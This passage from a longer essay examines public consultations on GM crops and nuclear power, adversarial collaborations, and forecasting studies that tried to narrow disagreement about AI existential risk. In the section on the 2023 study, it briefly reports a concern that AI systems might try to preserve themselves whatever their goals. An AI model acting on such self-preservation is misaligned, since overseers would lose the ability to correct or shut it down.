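| --- | --- | --- |
| Representativeness | Participants resemble the affected public | Volunteers were more hostile to GM food than the public |
| Independence | The process is unbiased | Participants generally thought the national meetings fair |
| Early involvement | People join as soon as value judgements matter | The public set the questions, but years after the dispute began |
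| Influence | The result affects policy | Minor |
| Transparency | People can see how decisions are made | The board held open meetings, but the link to policy was unclear |
| Resources | Participants have what they need to do the job | Too little time; people at national meetings had none to read the booklets |
| Task definition | The purpose is clear | The board was slow to define its aims |
| Structured dialogue | The discussion has a suitable structure | Small groups chose their own moderators, who reported to the whole meeting |
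| Cost-effectiveness | The event is worth the money | The evaluators left this out as too hard to establish |

The nine criteria mainly test whether a decision deserves to be seen as legitimate. None of them measures whether people's beliefs became more accurate, so an event could score well on all nine and still persuade ministers of something false. Participants who wanted to learn something had noticed a real gap in the list.

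The evaluators sent observers to most of the workshops, all six national meetings and two of the ten groups. They gave participants one questionnaire at the door and a longer one to take home, interviewed board members and followed the press coverage. They also commissioned the polling company MORI to interview a representative sample of 1,363 people in their homes just after the debate ended.

### Whom did the forms represent?

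In the survey, 36% of people opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. Some of the survey's questions closely matched those on the forms.

| View | Feedback forms | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not enough is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops might harm the environment | 91% | 63% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
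| GM crops could help the environment by needing fewer chemicals | 14% | 44% |
| GM crops could make food cheaper | 14% | 45% |
| Happy to eat GM food | 8% | 28% |

People who filled in the debate's forms and the wider public were fairly close on whether scientists knew enough about the health effects, but far apart on the benefits. Most people who filled in forms saw dangers and little else, while much of the public saw both dangers and benefits, a view that Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) call ambivalence in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*. Nick Pidgeon, who directed the research consortium, told FoodNavigator for *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) that outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings indicated. He also said the survey broadly supported several of the board's conclusions,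 including that many people were concerned about risk and wanted independent regulation.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of answers. The survey let people say they neither agreed nor disagreed, while the form offered only "don't know" to anyone in the middle. But this can't explain most of the gap, because among people who took a side on eating GM food, 38% were happy to eat it in the survey and only 9% on the forms.

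Self-selection can explain the rest. Filling in a form takes time and is very unlikely to change the result, so the people who do it mostly have strong feelings. In Britain in 2003, most people with strong feelings about GM food disliked it, and those who thought it was probably fine had little reason to take part.

Comparing the forms with the survey gives an estimate of how strong this effect was. In the survey, 46% of people were unhappy to eat GM food and 28% were happy to, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. On the forms the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If the debate changed nobody's mind, the first group must have been about 6.5 times as likely to return a form. The UK had roughly 47 million adults, so about one in 700 of those unwilling to eat GM food would have returned a form, compared with one in 4,500 of those willing. Because both groups were so large, this small difference in response rates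 was enough to produce the lopsided result without a mass campaign.

The biotechnology industry's trade body claimed that nearly 80% of the forms were "orchestrated by campaigning groups", according to a press report on GMWatch, and said that cluster analysis could identify them. The board's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this. Cluster analysis groups people by how similar their answers are, so it can't distinguish an organised campaign from a shared opinion. The board had checked 200 forms for copied text and found only three that repeated the same list of questions. This makes mass copying unlikely, but campaigners could still have encouraged their supporters to answer in their own words, and the forms would be a poor guide to public opinion whether or not they did.

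In March 2004 the Conservative spokesman John Whittingdale told Parliament that the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed growing GM crops commercially (Hansard, 2004).

The survey is also an imperfect guide, because only 19% of the people interviewed felt well informed about GM food, and some presumably formed an opinion only when asked. It is good evidence of what the public thought in 2003, but not of what people would have thought after studying the subject, which the ten groups were supposed to show.

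### Does learning about GM crops turn people against them?

The board's most disputed conclusion was that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with GM issues. If so, engagement strengthens opposition, whereas scientists who blame opposition on ignorance would expect it to weaken.

One of the board's two kinds of evidence was that people who were already engaged were more hostile than those who weren't. This is weak evidence, because their hostility may have led them to engage. The forms also contained some evidence against the claim. The 28% of people who had been to meetings on GM crops before the debate gave much the same answers as the 69% who hadn't. People who had watched the debate's video were generally very involved in its other activities too, yet they were less hostile than everyone else. The board suggested that this was because fewer of them were women or middle-aged.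 That may be right, but differences in age and sex might then also explain why other engaged groups were more hostile.

The ten groups are better evidence because the same people answered the same questions twice. In a letter to *Nature*, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend criticised the board for using these groups as a control to check whether the volunteers' views were typical of the public. The Open University reports that the organisers then played down this use and emphasised that the groups showed how views developed over two weeks.

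That was the better defence, but 77 people are too few for a precise estimate of national opinion. Even if they had been a random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. They also met in groups of about eight, whose members heard the same arguments. If this made opinions within each group even mildly correlated (0.1), the margin would be about 14 points. A change in the same people's answers is easier to detect, but, as with the votes at staged debates, there was no control group to rule out causes other than the discussions, such as news coverage.

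Members filled in the questionnaire at the start of each meeting, so their second answers could reflect the first discussion and two weeks of reading, but not the second discussion. They chose much of that reading themselves, including newspaper articles. Different reading might have moved them toward GM food, as one evening of argument moved a New York audience in 2014. No evidence shows whether the change lasted.

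The evidence indicates only that a few dozen people who had not thought much about GM crops became more worried after two weeks of thinking about them, but did not come to oppose the whole technology. The groups also became surer of some benefits, so "harder" is a misleading description of the change. The result still conflicts with the expectation that information reassures people.

### What decided the matter?

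According to Just Food, many participants thought the government had already decided to allow GM crops and would ignore their views. In the MORI survey of the public, 59% agreed that the debate would make no difference because the government had made up its mind.

On 9 March 2004, Beckett announced that she would oppose the commercial growing of GM beet and oilseed rape under the methods used in the field trials, and approve one GM maize with conditions. The government's scientific advisers had made the same distinction in January, when they warned that growing the beet and oilseed rape would harm wild plants in the fields, as Times Higher Education's *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial* (2004) reported. People in the debate had given no reason to treat maize differently from beet, so the trials, rather than the debate, explain which crops the government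 approved.

Farmers in the trials had sprayed the ordinary maize with atrazine, a harsh herbicide that the European Union was phasing out, which made the GM maize look less harmful to wildlife by comparison. *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2004) argued that this invalidated the maize results. Beckett cited a new assessment by independent scientists, who thought the results still held. The public debate's 36,557 feedback forms could not have settled this dispute about evidence.

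The two expert studies left the government free to decide either way. Beckett told Parliament that the science review had found no verified harm to health after people and animals had eaten GM products for seven years, and no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops. The economic study found that the crops then available offered only small benefits to British farmers.

The debate may have affected the conditions placed on growing GM crops. Beckett promised legally backed rules to keep GM and other crops apart, and guidance for farmers who wanted to set up voluntary GM-free zones. She also said she would consult on compensation for farmers who lost money, and that the GM industry would have to fund it. She presented the approach as a response to the public's wish for caution, but her advisory commission had separately recommended the rules on keeping crops apart. Rowe and colleagues concluded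 that the debate had only a minor influence and that its results did not clearly feed into the policy. Ian Crute, director of the Rothamsted agricultural research centre, was pleased, telling the Science Media Centre that the government had acted on facts and not on "emotive rhetoric and opinion unsupported by evidence".

So participants were right to doubt their influence, but the government had not decided to approve every crop. It turned down two of the three, and nobody grew the third, a maize, commercially. Its developer, Bayer Cropscience, abandoned it on 30 March, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *fst journal* (2004). The maize's European consent was due to expire in October 2006, and Beckett expected no planting before spring 2005, so Bayer could have counted on two seasons at most before having to reapply with new evidence.

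A company's commercial decision ended the immediate dispute, but the two sides still disagreed about the risks. Public dislike of GM food probably contributed to that decision by making the market unattractive. There is little sign that GM Nation? added to that dislike. Shops had already withdrawn a GM tomato paste years before the debate. In the survey, 71% of people had never heard of the debate, and attitudes to GM food had barely changed since a similar survey in 2002.

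The law has since become more permissive for gene editing, a newer technique that can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 exempts edited plants from the GM rules in England if the same changes could have arisen through traditional breeding or natural processes. Parliament passed the Act without another national debate like GM Nation?, and the detailed regulations for plants came into force in November 2025. Bayer's maize would not qualify for the exemption because it contained a gene from a bacterium.

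## What did national debates on nuclear power decide?

In the GM debate, British ministers promised only to take the public's views into account. Governments that consulted the public about nuclear power have promised anything from nothing to a legally binding vote. The table compares exercises in Austria, the Netherlands and South Korea. Austria appears twice because it held public discussions and then a referendum.

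| Exercise | Question | Promise to follow the result | State of the project | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austrian information campaign, 1976–77 | Nuclear power in general, in ten subjects | None | Plant nearly finished | The main parties could not agree, and the chancellor called a referendum |
| Austrian referendum, 1978 | Whether to start the Zwentendorf plant | Legally binding | Plant finished | The plant never started |
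| Dutch Broad Societal Debate, 1981–83 | Energy policy, especially nuclear power | None | No new plant begun | The cabinet decided to build, then put the decision off after Chernobyl |
| South Korean deliberative poll, 2017 | Whether to finish two reactors | The president promised to respect the result | About 30% built | Construction resumed |

### Austria puts its experts on a platform

Austria began building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, in 1972. Both main parties favoured nuclear power, and at first only scattered local groups objected. By 1976 opposition had spread across the country. That September, Sweden's Social Democrats lost an election partly because of their nuclear policy, which worried Austria's Socialist chancellor, Bruno Kreisky. His government opened an information campaign on nuclear power the following month.

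*Kernenergie*, the campaign's brochure (Broda, Hinterhuber and colleagues, 1976), warned that experts could not yet answer many questions and that the discussions might only make those questions more precise. Parliament would make the final decision.

Ten groups of experts each took one subject, such as reactor safety, cost or the medical effects of radiation. They had to write a report and appear before the public. *Atomkraftwerke für Österreich?* describes the intended line-up as three supporters of nuclear power, three opponents and a chair who tried to be objective. It also reports that the public meetings often produced more heated argument than understanding.

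The organisers had hoped to reach people without firm opinions, but almost everyone who came was already an opponent, according to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, and the meetings helped the movement recruit in each state capital. In Linz, opponents occupied the platform and the meeting broke up. In Vienna in January 1977, about 1,000 people, some 90% of them opponents, attended a meeting and elected their own chair. This account comes from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) files that the historian Christian Forstner quotes in his chapter of Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (2020).

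The sociologist Helga Nowotny, who studied the campaign for the official record, thought it came too late. The organisers wanted people to learn first and discuss afterwards, but the audiences thought they already knew enough and wanted to talk to politicians. The plant was almost finished, and many suspected that the experts were there to cover for a decision the government had already made.

The experts did better in private. The group on waste heat, whose report is in the Bundespressedienst's *Kernenergie Band 4* (1977), estimated that Zwentendorf would warm the Danube by 0.6°C when the water was low, about as much as Vienna already did. Five of its six professors had no objection to nuclear power on these grounds. The sixth, the plant physiologist Karl Burian, rejected any further permanent warming of the river. He also objected that nobody had solved the storage of radioactive waste,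 which was not the group's subject. The group disagreed more about whether the warming was acceptable than about how large it would be.

The group on economic questions agreed almost completely, but its conclusion did not help the government. The electricity industry expected Austria to use 60,000 gigawatt-hours in 1985, over 9,000 more than the government's energy plan predicted. That difference was larger than the entire nuclear output planned for that year, so if the government's forecast was right, Austria would not need nuclear power in 1985. The group thought Austria could probably manage without it until 1990 too, if growth in electricity use slowed to about 4.3% a year, although there might be some shortages in the next few years.

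The campaign weakened the government's case in two ways. It gave scientists who opposed the plant an official platform, and two of them, Bernd Lötsch and Peter Weish, received ovations in Salzburg. It also made it easier for politicians to change sides, because they could now cite professors for either position. By 1978 the conservative People's Party still said it favoured nuclear power but refused, on safety grounds, to support starting Zwentendorf. Powell reports in *Austria may turn its back on nuclear energy* that Kreisky had told reporters that the more he looked into the question, the more safety issues remained unresolved.

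The campaign's effect on public opinion is harder to judge. In a May 1975 poll, 55% of Austrians thought nuclear plants were more dangerous than other power stations, and after the campaign 64% did. Alexander Tollmann, a geologist who led one of the groups opposing the plant, took this as proof that the campaign had backfired. But the meetings reached only about 8,000 people directly, and the news had also covered the Swedish election and protests in West Germany.

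### Who decided the Austrian referendum?

On 5 November 1978, 50.47% of Austrian voters rejected the start-up of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. About 30,000 votes separated the two sides, according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich.

The referendum asked a narrower question than the information campaign had, but people could still vote for reasons other than the plant. Kreisky had said he would resign if he lost, and Forstner thinks that some conservatives who favoured nuclear power voted against Zwentendorf to get rid of him. *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) also describes the vote as indirectly a contest between government and opposition. Turnout was 64.1%, compared with over 91% at general elections, and Kreisky's party failed to mobilise its own supporters. Kreisky stayed in office despite losing, and won the next year's election.

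The regional results suggest that much of the opposition was older than the information campaign. In Vorarlberg, the westernmost state, 84.4% voted against the plant. People there had been protesting since 1971 against a planned Swiss nuclear plant just across the border, with the support of the main local newspaper. Without Vorarlberg's votes, Austria would have voted to start the plant. With 84.4% against, about 44,000 votes were enough to produce the national lead of 30,000, and Vorarlberg, which had some 300,000 inhabitants, cast far more than that. But the vote was so close that the information campaign could also have tipped the result.

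The IAEA, by contrast, treated the defeat mainly as a failure of communication. At a meeting it held 18 days after the vote, participants discussed how to present nuclear power better. They recommended audiences of no more than 50 and speakers who admitted the risks from the start, and advised against comparing those risks with those of an hour's skiing or drinking half a bottle of wine. The advice was sensible, but better speakers would not have changed the forecast that Austria might not need the electricity.

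Parliament accepted the result and in December passed, without a dissenting vote, a law banning electricity generation by nuclear fission. But the plant's supporters had not changed their minds, and Socialist governments kept looking for a way to start it until a final attempt failed in 1985. Forstner therefore dates Austria's final rejection of nuclear power to before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Bayer argues that the controversy ended only with Chernobyl, and that the political parties, more than the protest movement, then made opposition to nuclear power part of Austria's national identity. Their dates differ partly because Forstner is dating the rejection of nuclear power and Bayer the end of the controversy.

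### The Dutch debate and the cabinet that ignored it

The Dutch government decided in principle in 1974 to build three new nuclear plants. It consulted the public after that decision but before construction started, when people should have had more influence than the Austrians had over a nearly finished plant. A surcharge on energy use to pay for new nuclear technology helped to mobilise opponents, and the two sides reached a stalemate. To end it, the government accepted a proposal from moderate civic groups for a national debate on energy (Hagendijk and Terpstra (2004), in *Technology Risk and Democracy*). In 1980 it said that its 1974 decision could serve as the basis for this debate, according to the economics journal ESB (1980).

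A steering group under Maurits de Brauw, a businessman and former science minister, ran the debate in two phases. From September 1981 to October 1982 it collected facts and opinions. It received 3,952 submissions, ranging from full reports to pamphlets and lists of signatures, and worked out four scenarios for the country's future energy supply (Kernenergie in Nederland's *Zoek*). The public discussed the scenarios in 1983 at about 2,000 meetings. Hundreds of schools gave lessons on energy, and the organisers distributed 1.1 million copies of a newspaper, about one for every five households.

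Hagendijk and Terpstra describe the Dutch debate as being as much about the debate itself as about nuclear power. People had good reason to wonder whether it would matter, because the cabinet announced before the final report appeared that the country's two nuclear plants would stay open whatever the outcome (Kernenergie in Nederland's *Brede Maatschappelijke Discussie*).

Most participants opposed new plants. The final report, published on 23 January 1984, was more cautious. Its main conclusion was that there was no obvious case for deciding to expand at that time. One newspaper's headline was "Not much wiser", according to *De BMD en de kosten van de energievoorziening* (Daey Ouwens and De Hoo, 1984).

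About a year later, the cabinet decided to build at least two plants with a combined capacity of at least 2,500 megawatts, more than four times that of the existing two (Kernenergie in Nederland's *Regering en parlement*). This did not strictly contradict the report's conclusion that 1984 was too early for a decision, since it was now 1985. But people who had spent evenings arguing against new plants could hardly have seen it as a response to their arguments. In March 1985 a member of the steering group spoke at a study day organised by Somso on how far the cabinet had taken the debate into account.

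The government probably learned little from the debate that it could not have worked out for itself. In February 1983, before most of the meetings, Van der Geest (1983) noted in ESB that forecasts of energy use had fallen, which weakened the case for new plants. Meanwhile, the recession had weakened the environmental movement, and with it the case for closing existing plants. He wrote that if these factors proved decisive, the debate would conclude that everything should stay as it was. A year later, the steering group recommended something close to that. His forecast suggests that 2,000 meetings had little effect on the conclusion, though some participants may have changed their minds.

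The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. On 7 May, two weeks before a general election, the Dutch government and parliament agreed to put off the decision on further nuclear power until they had more information (Zom (1988), in *Samenvatting project herbezinning kernenergie*). The country never built the two plants it had been considering.

The debate may still have affected this outcome by delaying construction. If the government had started building in 1981 instead of opening a discussion, at least one plant might have been well advanced by 1986 and much more expensive to abandon. The old plants, after all, kept running after the accident. Opponents did not persuade the cabinet, which changed its mind only after the accident, but they gained several years in which it built nothing.

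Even this closure lasted only about a generation. In June 2009 the energy company Delta began the environmental procedure for a second plant at Borssele, and the coalition that took office in 2010 agreed to license any new plant that met the requirements (*Kernenergie schuivende posities* (2018)). Delta later shelved its project, but since 2021 Dutch cabinets have again been planning new reactors.

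### How did South Korea choose both more and less nuclear power?

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and scrap two unfinished reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They were about 30% complete, and the builders had reportedly spent $1.4 billion on them (Power Magazine). Moon let a citizens' panel decide whether to cancel them. The operator suspended work for three months, at an expected cost of 100 billion won, or about $88 million (World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*).

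The method was a deliberative poll. James Fishkin, the American political scientist who devised it, explained in the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* how to judge whether this poll succeeded. The participants should closely resemble the general public in their opinions as well as their ages and backgrounds, and they should have good conditions for thinking about the issue.

The poll did well on the first test. The commission in charge telephoned about 20,000 people and chose 500 of those who were willing to take part, matching the sample on sex, age and opinion of the reactors. According to Participedia, 478 of the 500 attended an orientation day in September and 471 completed the process. Only 6% dropped out, but people who refused at the start may have differed in ways the matching missed.

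Participants received a 70-page sourcebook, heard lectures by competing experts, questioned them and talked in small groups (The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017)). The final session ran from 13 to 15 October. The commission reported people's views on the two reactors for three of the four surveys. The last column of the table leaves out the undecided.

| Survey | Resume | Stop | Undecided | Resume, among those who had decided |
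| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, by telephone | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57% |
| Third, at the start of the final session | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59% |
| Fourth, at the end | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59% |
| Fourth, when everyone had to choose | 59.5% | 40.5% | – | 59.5% |

Support for resuming construction of the reactors rose by more than 20 points, and support for stopping it rose by 12. Among people who had an opinion, the balance moved by only two points between the first survey and the last, and not at all during the three-day final session. The process mainly helped undecided people make up their minds, and they divided in much the same way as those who already had an opinion.

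Like vote swings, these net figures could hide movement in both directions. The commission's chairman, Kim Ji-hyung, said that many people, especially those in their 20s and 30s, had changed their views (Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). There was again no control group, and three months of heavy news coverage could also have helped people decide.

The fourth survey also asked about nuclear power in general, and 53.2% of participants wanted South Korea to rely on it less, 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted more. Since 59.5% wanted to finish the two reactors, at least 12.7% (59.5 + 53.2 − 100), or about 60 people, must have wanted both to finish them and to reduce nuclear power. If the overlap was that small, neither view would have had a majority without these people.

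Their position was consistent. Suppose a reactor costs $10 billion to build and is worth $8 billion after allowing for its risks. Nobody should start building it. But once the builders have spent $3 billion, finishing it costs only another $7 billion, so it is worth completing. Someone who believed these figures would vote to complete Shin-Kori 5 and 6 and oppose every reactor after them.

Both sides could therefore claim support from the same 471 people. The American nuclear advocate Michael Shellenberger described the restart as "choosing wisdom over ideology" (*Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, The New Atlantis). Moon's office said it respected the recommendation (Aju Daily). His government then let the work resume and, within days, published a plan to cancel other new reactors and cut the total from 24 to 14 by 2038.

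Jung gives a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The vote to resume exceeded half by much more than that, but the share who wanted less nuclear power, measured at 53.2%, could have been just under half. Supporters of nuclear power complained that the commission had exceeded its remit, since the government had set it up to consider two reactors, not all of energy policy.

The materials also drew complaints. The commission wrote the sourcebook's first two chapters, on the procedure and on the background to nuclear power, and each side wrote one of the other two. This was fair to both sides, but it left participants to work out which of two conflicting claims was right. Arguments over the contents delayed the book, which the commission mailed on 28 September, 12 days after the orientation and only about two weeks before the final session. The two sides also disagreed about whether researchers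 from state-funded institutes should be allowed to speak in favor of the reactors.

A more basic objection is that a national sample gives someone who lives beside the reactors no more say than someone on the other side of the country. That is appropriate for deciding national energy supply, but less obviously appropriate for deciding who should bear the risk of an accident. The commission could not have fixed this by improving the sourcebook.

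Later governments kept the reactors but not the phase-out, which Yoon Suk Yeol abandoned after becoming president in 2022. He also revived two of the reactors that Moon had cancelled. In January 2026, under Lee Jae-myung, a government survey found that about 90% of respondents considered nuclear power necessary, and officials were expected to go ahead with two more reactors (Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*). Adding up the figures in Financial News' *Over 60% of the public supports nuclear power plants* (2026) gives 69.5% support for building new plants in Gallup Korea's part of the survey and 61.9% in Realmeter's.

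This shows that the panel's authority covered only the decision Moon had promised to hand over. It doesn't show that the panel was wrong in 2017, or that its members later changed their minds. The respondents to the 2026 survey were different people, answering a different question that they had not spent a month studying.

### Did the promise make the difference?

In the two cases where the government had promised in advance to follow the result, it did so. In the other two it had made no such promise and kept the decision for itself, as British and German politicians did after the hearings on Windscale and Gorleben. Promises may have mattered less than this pattern suggests, because politicians choose when to make them. Kreisky apparently expected to win his referendum. Moon had a campaign pledge that would have been expensive to keep, and the panel gave him a respectable way to abandon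 it. A government that badly wants a particular result is less likely to risk such a promise.

To promise to obey the result of a debate, a government also needs to ask a yes-or-no question. The Dutch cabinet could not have made that promise for a debate about all of energy policy, because 2,000 meetings would not have produced a single instruction. Asking about one plant solves that problem but usually leaves the larger dispute open. Austria was an exception because it had only one plant, so rejecting Zwentendorf in effect meant rejecting nuclear power altogether.

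The timing of a debate seems to matter less than one might expect. The Dutch debate took place before construction and had little direct influence, while the Austrian vote stopped Zwentendorf, a plant that was ready to run. Money already spent probably helped the reactors in South Korea, but it did not save Zwentendorf. Whether the government has publicly committed itself may matter more, since it can lose face as well as money by changing its mind.

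In February 2022 French President Emmanuel Macron announced that he wanted the state-controlled company EDF to build six new reactors, beginning with two at Penly in Normandy. The independent commission that runs France's public debates opened one on the programme that October. The commission reports the arguments, and the developer has to reply, but French law does not let the commission recommend for or against a project.

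In November, less than a week after the debate opened, the government presented a bill to speed up the construction of reactors. In January 2023, with a month of the debate left, the Senate passed the bill and added a clause abolishing a legal target to reduce nuclear power's share of electricity. The commission protested that this undermined the debate. In June, a few days after the bill became law, EDF announced that it would continue with the project.

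Similarly, in July 2005 the French parliament had endorsed the construction of a new type of reactor before the public debate on building the first one, at Flamanville, opened that October. In both cases people could still raise objections and influence the details, but politicians had already taken a position on the main question.

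## Do opposing experts change their minds when they work together?

At the end of the nuclear debate in New York, Daniel Poneman wondered whether the four speakers could get closer to agreement in private, with proper analysis to work from. Scientists sometimes try this in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study and publish the results together. They have no audience to win over, and they must say in advance what evidence would count against them.

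The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method. Scientists usually argue in print: one team publishes a finding, a critic publishes a comment, and the team publishes a reply. Kahneman thought that science would accumulate knowledge better if opponents worked together. Projects differ in their details, but these are the main steps:

1. Each side describes the other's position fairly, without caricature.
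2. The two sides agree on a test, and each writes down what it expects to happen.
3. Before anyone collects data, they agree which results should make each side change its view.
4. A neutral arbiter helps to settle arguments about the design, and sometimes analyses the data.
5. Both sides publish the results in a joint paper, which can list whatever they still dispute.

In a 2001 project, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig tested their disagreement about a famous reasoning error, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. After reading about Linda, a fictional woman who cares about social justice, many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought people would stop making this mistake if researchers asked how many women like Linda fit each description and made clear what "and" meant. In the joint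 experiments, asking about numbers was not enough by itself, but with Hertwig's clearer wording the error disappeared once the researchers removed some filler questions. The two men agreed on these results but interpreted them differently.

Opponents can also design a poor test together. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, explains how. If theories try to explain different things, one may clearly predict the result of an experiment while its rivals need extra assumptions to predict anything. When a rival theory's prediction fails, the theory's supporters can blame the assumptions. The opponents may also compromise on an experiment that has little to do with the core of any theory.

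### What do former adversaries report?

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had changed. They contacted 87 participants in 18 projects, mostly in psychology and economics, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed and 24% that they had not. The other 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated, such as saying that each theory had "evolved a bit". The question was whether "either of you" had shifted, so some of the 34% may have meant only their opponents.

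The respondents all came from projects that had led to a publication or were close to one, and nobody from an abandoned project replied. The true share would be 11% if none of the 58 people who didn't reply had seen any change in beliefs, and 78% if all of them had. Even this range leaves out projects that collapsed before anyone outside heard of them, which are probably the ones where opponents got on worst.

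None of the 29 respondents said that the results had favoured their opponent's view more than their own, while five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. One said that people don't change their minds much but become a little more open. If adversarial collaborations often produced a clear loser, the survey should have included a few, unless losers were less likely to respond. Perhaps the results rarely favour one side. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought that the results had not warranted it, because both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. Alternatively, people may interpret even jointly designed tests in their own favour.

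Most respondents still thought the effort worthwhile. They found these projects harder than ordinary ones, mainly because of long arguments over methods, but most rated the resulting work better than their other papers, and nobody rated it worse. Serious conflict was rare, partly thanks to the arbiters, who sometimes paused a heated meeting or negotiated with each side separately by email. Of the 29 respondents, 27 would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions.

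AI might reduce the work of adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* to help scientists on opposite sides of a dispute about how much members of minority groups stand out. An AI assistant could plausibly summarize each position or suggest experiments that neither side had considered. In a dispute about the dangers of AI, however, the more worried side might not accept an AI assistant as neutral.

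### Four months of persuasion

Experiments can't test whether AI will cause human extinction, so researchers who wanted to bring the two sides together used forecasts. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

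The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams that contained only experts or only superforecasters. Next, they worked in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and explanations that helped others predict accurately. Participants therefore had a reason to share their best arguments.

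The tournament produced the estimates of the risk of extinction from AI mentioned earlier, 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters. For a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

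Their explanation was that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they can't be embarrassed by being proved wrong. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon, unlike forecasts for 2024. In support of this explanation, they found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These people also overestimated how worried others were.

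Careful forecasters could also produce part of this pattern. Someone who expected ordinary progress for a few years and great danger after that would make unusual forecasts only about the long term. But they would have no obvious reason to misjudge what other people thought.

The tournament might also have failed to persuade anyone for practical reasons. Some participants said that discussion dwindled over the months, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Critics said that many of the experts knew little about machine learning, and that superforecasters new to the subject needed more than a few months of part-time discussion to absorb the arguments.

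### Eight weeks on AI risk

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to fix these problems with a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of these concerned participants.

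Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The sceptics and the concerned participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, which in this project were questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Most of the answers were due by 2030. Moderators joined about 35 of the calls. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned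 participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. But this overstates how much the groups persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention and a statement by leading figures in AI made a slowdown more likely. Only one of the six gave a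 reason that sounds like an argument about the risk itself, which was that they had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

Some of the people who held this concern seem to have become less worried in 2023 because it was gaining legitimacy. This is reasonable if a recognised danger is more likely to get a response. It also means that a campaigner who succeeds in alarming a government may have to lower their own estimate of the risk, and that two groups' views can converge because of the news rather than their discussions.

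Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap:

- The groups had not engaged with each other enough or did not understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They had different views of how the world works, which affected far more than their views on AI.

Simple misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain the groups' disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other group had written. Concerned participants knew, for example, that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard. The sceptics knew that the concerned group shared Bengio's worry that AI systems might try to preserve themselves whatever their goals.

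However, the sceptics' summaries left out at least one important argument, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the institute's online account of the study. The concerned group's own list included the argument that humanity would need many things to go right to survive, but the sceptics did not mention it. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. People may be able to list an opponent's arguments without seeing why the opponent finds them convincing.

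### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When AI first causes one of these harms | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
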